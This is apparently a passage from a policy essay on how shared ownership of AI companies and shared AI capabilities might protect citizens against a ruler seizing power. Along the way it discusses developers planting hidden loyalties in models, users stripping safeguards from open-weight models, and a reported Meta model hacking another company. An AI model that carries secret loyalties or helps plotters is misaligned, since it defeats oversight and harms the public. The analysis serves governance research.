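Alaska's Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices left the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the legislature had to approve the money for the dividend like any other spending and that the governor could veto it. Alaskans therefore had no legal claim to the fund's income, and their dividend was still a transfer that depended on the legislature and governor.

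Norway has saved much of its oil revenue in a fund that invests abroad. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, while parliament decides how much of the money to spend. Trammell and Ho point out that Norway uses the income for public services instead of paying it to individuals. A guideline limits spending to the fund's expected long-term return, but a later parliament could change that guideline. The arrangement depends on parties accepting limits on one another and on voters being able to punish those parties.

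A company can also weaken a fund's influence by issuing new shares. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the new investors received about 14% of the company. A public fund that owned 5% before the sale and bought no new shares would have owned 4.3% afterwards. If the new shares sold at a fair price, the fund would have lost influence but not money. To keep its share of the votes, a fund needs either the right to buy new shares and the money to do so, or a special class of shares whose voting power cannot fall.

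The owners whose shares a fund would take are the most likely to resist it. Politicians might welcome it as a way to gain power over AI companies. A president who controlled a fund with half the votes in every large AI company could replace directors who refused to give him secret access to their companies' systems. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that presidential democracies may be less stable because they concentrate power in the presidency, which makes it more threatening to those who lose the office. A fund under the president's control would add to that power.

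### Accounts that people cannot sell

A government could instead put shares in an account for each person and forbid them to sell the shares. They would receive the dividends and could perhaps leave the account to their children. The government would also have to forbid borrowing against the account, because otherwise people could pledge all their future dividends to a lender for cash today.

The United States adopted a limited version in 2025. Under that year's budget law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. At a return of 7% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then. The accounts give children a legal claim to some capital, but not enough to live on.

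Index fund managers normally vote the shares held in accounts like these. If such accounts grew to hold most of the AI industry, a few fund managers could decide who sat on AI companies' boards. The law could let account holders vote directly or elect trustees to vote for them, though many people might not take part.

A legislature could tax the accounts, delay withdrawals or order managers to buy government debt instead of shares. A ruler could freeze one opponent's account as easily as stop her dividend. Cancelling everyone's account would be harder to disguise than cutting a fund's payout, since each person would see her balance disappear. How strongly companies resisted would depend on how the government acquired the shares. If it bought them at the market price, taxpayers would pay, and existing owners would have little reason to object unless they paid most of the taxes.

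The ban on sales protects poor people from having to sell in a crisis, but it also prevents them from using the capital to resist a power grab. An official on strike, for example, could not sell her shares to buy food. Allowing each person to withdraw a year's expenses in an emergency would help, if a body outside the ruler's control decided what counted as an emergency.

### Shares held outright

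People who own shares outright can vote and sell them as they like, but ownership may not stay widespread for long.

In the early 1990s, the Russian government gave almost all citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or gave them to investment funds that later failed. Managers and other insiders gained control of many companies. In 1995, under a separate scheme called "loans for shares", the government let a few well-connected bankers acquire large stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metals companies. So ownership became concentrated partly because citizens sold their vouchers and partly because the government made deals with the rich.

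Poverty, high inflation and poor information made Russians particularly likely to sell, but ownership can become concentrated even without these conditions. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and controlling it would bring a buyer political and business advantages worth another $50 billion. He offers its small shareholders 5% more than the market price for 51% of the shares. The premium costs him $25.5 billion, so he gains if they accept. Each shareholder knows that keeping her few shares will not stop him, so she sells, and he takes control of the company.

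A limit on how much any one person may own could prevent this, if officials could detect buyers who act through friends or shell companies. The limit would also apply to founders who already own more than it allows, and they would oppose it most strongly. Large shareholders can also dilute small ones by issuing cheap shares to themselves, and usually only the courts can stop them. Confiscating the shares would offend millions of people, but a ruler would need to control only a few share registers and banks to do it.

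### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy document released on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). According to a passage in Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to provide the fund's first assets. The fund could then invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

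OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the fund no legal status and describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press criticises the fund's mechanisms as vague, and Futurism objects that it would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. Investing in many kinds of company would reduce that risk but give the public less influence over the few companies that build the most capable AI.

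By July, journalists were reporting a more specific offer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of non-binding talks with White House officials about donating 1–5% of the company's equity to start the fund. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would receive about $9 a year, which is too little to persuade many officers to refuse to join a coup. Similar donations from all the large AI companies would help, but the payments would remain small unless the companies grew enormously.

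A donated stake avoids the danger of a coup by angry owners because they agreed to it, but they may expect something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion. But governments already have a financial interest in companies' success because they tax profits, so the stake would add to an existing conflict of interest.

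Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger fund in a bill he introduced on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual payout could provide more than $1,000 for every American. At that rate, paying the $20,000 dividend used in the earlier examples would require a fund about 20 times larger.

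A payout of 5% may also be hard to sustain. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to raise the money, its stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years. The public would gradually give up its control of the companies, though its remaining shares could still grow in value. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public's fund would still lose value if their price fell.

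A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Critics object that this would give seven people too much power, and the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes their influence as "sweeping". If the commission decided by simple majority, a president seeking to use the AI industry for a power grab might need to win over only four people.

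The bill would also make companies split their AI businesses from their other businesses, so that the public received its stake in the AI part. The split could take years, giving the owners more time to resist. They would probably start with lawsuits and election spending, as they did against California's much smaller wealth tax.

Meanwhile, the US government was already buying stakes in private companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since the start of Trump's second term, worth about $30 billion in total. In one, the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. The value of that stake rose to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. Analysts say many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. The portfolio shows that a government can quickly become a large shareholder,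 but it doesn't give citizens a claim to the profits.

The kind of assets a fund owns could matter as much as the amount. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that AI software will eventually become so abundant that production is limited mainly by physical capital such as chips and robots. The owners of that capital would then receive almost all income. On this view, a fund that held only shares in software companies could miss most of the gains. The result assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to production. A company with the only good AI model could charge much more, so a fund would be safer owning both software companies and physical capital.

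Growiec and colleagues recommend either giving everyone capital or paying a basic income from taxes on capital, since both would reduce inequality. Their model contains no coups or elections, so it cannot show whether the capital or the basic income would be harder for a ruler to take away.

### What makes a ruler respect ownership

Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, ask how any law can bind people with nobody above them. In their model, the people in power decide how to divide power and resources. Any group can rebel against this arrangement, including some or all of those who made it.

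Rulers promise to respect investors' property because they want the economy to grow. But once the investors have built something, the rulers would rather take it. They can do so by replacing their own arrangement with a new one, which amounts to a coup from inside the government.

Bigger payments cannot solve this problem in the model. Money that makes one group more loyal has to come from another group, which then has more reason to rebel. The only solution is to share power among more people than the rulers would later like. For example, suppose ten people share power, and a coup among them would leave six in charge. The six who expect to keep their places outnumber the four who would lose theirs. If 20 people shared power at the start, the 14 who would lose their places could probably stop the other six.

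These extra power-holders protect investors' property by defending their own positions, whether or not they care about investors. Judges, state governors and opposition leaders might likewise protect citizens' AI shares without owning any, if the ruler could not cancel the shares without also removing these power-holders. A fund would be safer if several such groups had to approve any change to it.

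Guimaraes and Sheedy disagree with Acemoglu and Robinson about how much security the vote provides. They argue that a majority of voters would often gain by seizing a rich minority's property, so elections alone do not secure ownership. They point out that property became much safer in England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, although few poor people gained the vote. But when the whole public owns the capital, the majority has a reason to defend it, so elections may protect it better than they protect a rich minority's property.

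The model also suggests why a ruler might treat citizens' shares worse than other people's. He respects investors' property partly to keep them investing. Citizens who received their shares for free may have no more money to invest, so he loses little by cancelling those shares. He would have to be more careful if citizens held the same kind of shares as pension funds and foreign investors, because confiscating some would frighten the owners of the rest. But even this protection would disappear if AI systems could build new data centres for him without outside money.

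Everyone in the model has the same ability to fight, but if one person controlled an AI army, giving a hundred officials a formal vote on the fund would not make them powerful enough to defend it. They would have to control something he could not do without, such as part of the army.

### Acting while people can still bargain

If ownership depends on power, people should try to secure it before they lose that power. *Position*, the paper that proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so, cites the Industrial Revolution as evidence. From about 1790 to 1830, British output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated, because workers displaced by machines could not demand a share of the gains. Even if new jobs eventually appeared, people could be worse off for decades.

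The paper recommends a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Models process text in small units called tokens, and providers often charge by the token. At a 10% rate, $1 of usage would incur 10 cents of tax. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count and report it to the government. The tax would apply only to final consumers' use, so businesses would not pay extra to use AI in production.

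A token tax on people's own use of AI could work soon, but the paper proposes it only for a stage when people still do most of the consuming. If AI systems later became the main buyers as well as the main producers, the tax would raise relatively little, while shares would still pay their owners. A government could therefore spend early revenue from the tax on shares for the public, who would then have a claim on future profits even though the tax revenue may decline.

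Buying early could also be cheaper. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November, so the March price of a 1% stake would have bought only about 0.7% in November. But valuations can also fall. OpenAI had hoped for $1.4 trillion and scaled back its plans after investors grew more cautious. A fund that bought at the peak might lose public support when prices dropped.

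The stronger reason to act early is that owners would find it harder to fight back. The owner in the earlier example would attempt a coup to save half his shares only if he thought its chance of success was above 57%. While he still needs thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers, his chances are probably far lower. If AI systems that obey him could do their work, the same reform might provoke him to seize power.

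People could use this time to seek lasting control of a fund instead of a larger first dividend. They could demand trustees whom the president cannot dismiss, voting rights that later share issues cannot dilute, and courts able to enforce both protections.

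## Giving people AI capabilities instead of income

Trustees and courts can protect the income people receive from an AI fund, but income mainly lets people buy things. Someone with a capable AI system could also start a business, search a ministry's accounts for fraud or organise a strike in a hundred towns at once. Sharing capabilities might therefore restore some of the bargaining power that people lose when machines can do their jobs.

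How much leverage people regain from AI capabilities depends on what a ruler would lose if they refused to cooperate. If a shopkeeper who rents an AI system stops using it in protest, the company loses only her fee. To have the leverage of a striking worker, she must control something the ruler needs.

The table compares five forms of sharing. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, and an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user.

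| What people get | Who could switch it off | Needs hardware that others own | Value against a ruler with far more AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a company's model | The company, or a government that pressures it | Yes | Gives advice and exposes abuses while access lasts |
| A personal agent | The company that runs it | Usually | Also helps people organise |
| An open-weight model | Nobody, once many people have copies | Only for large models | Finds and spreads information, but loses direct contests |
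| A share of computing power | Whoever controls the data centre | Yes | Hurts him if he cannot replace it quickly |
| Access for legislatures, courts and the press | The company or the government, unless the law stops them | Usually | Helps people who already have legal powers or an audience |

### Access that somebody can switch off

OpenAI's head of policy argued for a "right to AI" in 2025, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper treats access to AI as a requirement for taking part in the modern economy, according to Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance*. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI had earlier lobbied against a California bill that included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The bill also contained safety rules, so OpenAI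 may not have objected to the cluster itself.

Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, proposes a more specific right. The government would give every American a monthly allowance of AI tokens to spend with any certified provider, and a charge on the largest AI companies could pay for it. To show the need, he imagines Maria, a taqueria owner in Laredo whose landlord's attorney has used AI to draft her eviction notice. Her own free chatbot stops after five exchanges.

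Giving people AI capabilities would cost much less than a large dividend. An allowance of $50 a month for 100 million people would cost $60 billion a year, or 3% of the $2 trillion cost of the earlier $20,000 dividend. A country could therefore afford to share capabilities long before it could afford to replace people's wages.

Frazier prefers several providers because he thinks a single company supplying everyone's computing power would have too much control. He raises this objection to "universal basic compute", a similar idea that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2024. Everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, and TechSpot quotes Altman as saying that people could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. By 2026, according to the newsletter writer Weeks, Altman had lost some faith in a basic income and favoured collective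 ownership of computing power or company shares.

With several providers, Maria could switch if one cut her off. But the government would pay for her tokens and decide which providers to certify, so a ruler could stop her allowance as easily as he could stop a dividend.

He might even gain more leverage over her. Suppose AI raises her annual taqueria income from $20,000 to $50,000. Losing access to AI would then cost her $30,000 a year, more than losing the dividend would.

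In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg makes the more ambitious proposal to distribute superintelligence widely by giving everyone a highly capable personal agent. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he worries more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others discuss. Access would be free or affordable, and people who wanted more computing power would bid for it at auction.

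Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone*, replies that Meta would own the infrastructure, write the rules and ship the updates: "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." The auction would also let a ruler outbid the people organising against him in a political crisis, when they needed computing power most. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks Meta's path would end with AI replacing people and leaving them powerless (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

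Open-weight models avoid dependence on a provider, because nobody can take back every copy. But people still depend on whoever trained the model. For this reason, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that running AI on one's own devices is necessary but not sufficient for independence. If the developer had planted a hidden loyalty in the model, every downloaded copy would contain it.

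Open models also tend to be weaker because companies usually keep their best models private, as the leading companies still did in 2026. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every six months and the public's models were a year behind the ruler's, the ruler's models could do tasks four times as long. If AI began to automate its own research and the length doubled every month, then with the same lag they could do tasks more than 4,000 times as long. A year-old model might still spot a forged invoice, but it would be little use against a cyberattack planned by the newer one.

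### A share of computing power that citizens could withhold

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes giving each citizen a personal key to a share of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to someone else. Citizens could then withhold their shares, which the paper compares to workers withholding their labour. The paper argues that wealth alone would not be enough, because whoever provides it could later stop.

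Suppose AI produces 100 a year, in proportion to the computing power in use, and citizens hold the keys to 30% of that power. The ruler cancels an election, and they all switch off their shares. Output falls to 70. His companies add new machines at a steady rate and make up the whole difference after T years. They lose 30 a year at first and nothing by the end, so the average loss is 15 a year and the total is

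15 × T.

If staying in office is worth 20 to the ruler, he gives way only if replacing the citizens' share would take more than 16 months.

This assumes that the companies had been using the citizens' shares for free. If they had been paying fees to lease those shares, they would save those fees, just as an employer saves the wages of workers who strike. The last column of the table assumes fees of 10 a year.

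| Time needed to replace the citizens' share | Output lost | Loss after subtracting saved fees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75 | 25 |
| 3 years | 45 | 15 |
| 1 year | 15 | 5 |
| 1 month | 1.25 | 0.4 |

With these fees, the ruler would hold out even if replacement took three years. The more the companies pay citizens for computing power, the less they lose when citizens withdraw it. The cost of new chips and power stations would add to the ruler's losses, so citizens would have the most leverage while these were scarce.

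Before cancelling the election, a ruler could build enough spare computing capacity that he would lose nothing. Inspectors might notice, because computing power is easy to detect and measure and only a handful of firms control the production of chips, according to research cited in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a ruler could also easily find the citizens' machines if computing power is easy to detect.

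Growth would help him too. If his computing power doubled every year, his 70 would become 100 in about six months. If the citizens received none of the new machines while the country's total doubled, their share would fall from 30% to 15% in a year. The keys would therefore have to cover a fixed fraction of all machines, including future ones. Growiec and colleagues similarly argue that if everyone had a right to a share of capital income, that income would grow automatically with the country's capital.

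They also argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate these rights, or the policy would stop reducing inequality. Altman's plan to let people resell their computing power could fail for this reason. Even if the law banned sales, someone who leased her key for 20 years would effectively have sold it. Monthly leases would let people withdraw their shares while doing so still mattered.

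Companies might also move their machines abroad, out of reach of the keys. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution to a public capital fund on its domestic sales. A law could similarly require companies to give citizens computing power in proportion to their domestic sales.

Power station operators can strike and stop something a ruler cannot do without, even if they make up a tiny fraction of the workforce. Citizens with keys would have less leverage in a strike, because computing power is much more interchangeable. If the army and police needed only 5% of it, the ruler could keep them running and let schools and shops go without, so citizens would have to control more than 95% to stop the army.

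Force would also work better against key holders than against skilled workers, because a ruler can threaten someone until she enters a password. Threatening millions of people would take time, so he might instead order the chip's designers to find a way around the lock. The proposal would work best if several independent institutions controlled the locks and the data centres, but much of the restraint on him would then come from those institutions.

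Citizens would also have to act together, because no single person's share would be large enough for the ruler to notice. Software could reduce this problem by letting people pledge to strike, then switching off their shares only once half the population had pledged. Someone would still have to run that software, and the ruler would try to shut it down first.

### Sharing with institutions instead of everyone

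Forethought recommends sharing different capabilities with different people. Almost anyone should be able to use AI for strategic advice. Employees and auditors should have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody can plant hidden loyalties that others cannot detect. Powerful hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems, while several parties monitor their use. Military capabilities should stay within government, but more than one government body should oversee them.

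AI companies were already doing part of this in 2026, when they gave only selected users access to their strongest hacking capabilities. But a company that chooses the users can favour its friends. Forethought wants auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature to have access to dangerous capabilities. It also wants companies to share information about their systems with several legislators from every major party, which would make it harder for one committee chairman to hide a problem. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends spreading powerful capabilities among several stakeholders, but warns that distributing them widely carries risks too.

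These proposals rely on powers that ordinary citizens lack. Suppose an AI system discovers that someone has altered the army's software to obey the president personally. A citizen can publish the evidence, but people may not believe her. A newspaper can check it and reach millions of readers, a legislature can demand records and cut off funding, and a court can order the army to stop using the software. But there are few of these institutions, so a plotter can bribe or threaten them more easily than he can a whole population.

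A calculation shows why the right number of institutions with access depends on the capability. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone will use the capability to plot a coup. Each institution with access has a 30% chance of discovering the plot in time, and a 1% chance of letting the capability leak to terrorists, who would do as much harm as the coup. The first institution lowers the chance of an undiscovered plot by 3 percentage points. The second lowers it by 2.1 points, because the first might already have found the plot, and the fourth lowers it by about 1 point. A fifth would lower it by 0.7 points but raise the chance of a leak by almost 1 point, so four is the best number.

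If a leak would do only a tenth as much harm, the best number rises to ten, and if it would do no harm, everyone should have access. The calculation assumes that the institutions search independently. If they all used an AI system with the same hidden loyalty, ten might find no more than one.

Institutions would also need somewhere to run their models if a company cut them off. A 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC, the European programme of publicly owned supercomputers, to open "AI Factories" where European users can train AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* notes that users of such public systems still have little say in how they are governed. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* warns that when governments build complete national AI systems, favoured suppliers tend to capture them. A court that switched to one of these suppliers would still be under a company's control.

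### When wide access helps plotters

The main objection to giving everyone powerful AI is that some people would use it to kill. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make catastrophic attacks easier. They also stress that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. This protects citizens from a ruler who wants their AI back, but it also means nobody could recall a model that turned out to help people build a biological weapon. AI systems can also do damage their makers did not intend. One of Meta's models hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay.

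Forethought replies that most capabilities could be public with negligible risk, and that even the dangerous ones should not belong to just one person. It also warns that a capability nobody is supposed to use is not necessarily safe, because someone who got around the restrictions might become its only user, which is the worst outcome for preventing coups.

Wide access could also help small groups of plotters. A colonel with no AI laboratory could ask a public model which officers to recruit and when to act. A system that refused and recorded such requests would help him less, but users can often remove those safeguards from an open-weight model.

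Whether wide access helps plotters or defenders more depends on what each side lacks. AI that could expose within minutes the kind of false victory broadcast described in Singh's theory would help the defenders. A new way to hack military drones would help the plotters until someone fixed the weakness, which is the reason for giving hacking tools first to the people who secure those systems.

The last objection is that having the same AI as a ruler does not help citizens much if he can run far more copies of it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if such systems were as efficient as the brain. A citizens' group with the same model might be able to run only a hundred.

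Suppose citizens have computing power c, a ruler has r, and the citizens' chance of winning a contest is

cᵐ/(cᵐ + rᵐ),

where a larger m means that scale matters more. If citizens have 30% of the computing power and the ruler has the rest, their chance is 30% when m is 1, about 16% when m is 2, and only 3% when m is 4. These chances assume that the citizens act as one. A group with only 3% of the computing power, facing the ruler alone when m is 2, would have about one chance in 500.

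Scale probably matters a great deal in designing weapons or breaking into a well-defended network. It may matter much less in finding evidence of a crime, because one clear document can be enough. If m were 0.1, an auditor with a thousandth of the computing power would still have a 33% chance of exposing a plot that the ruler was using all the rest to hide. But exposing it would help only if soldiers, officials or rival owners of AI could still stop him.
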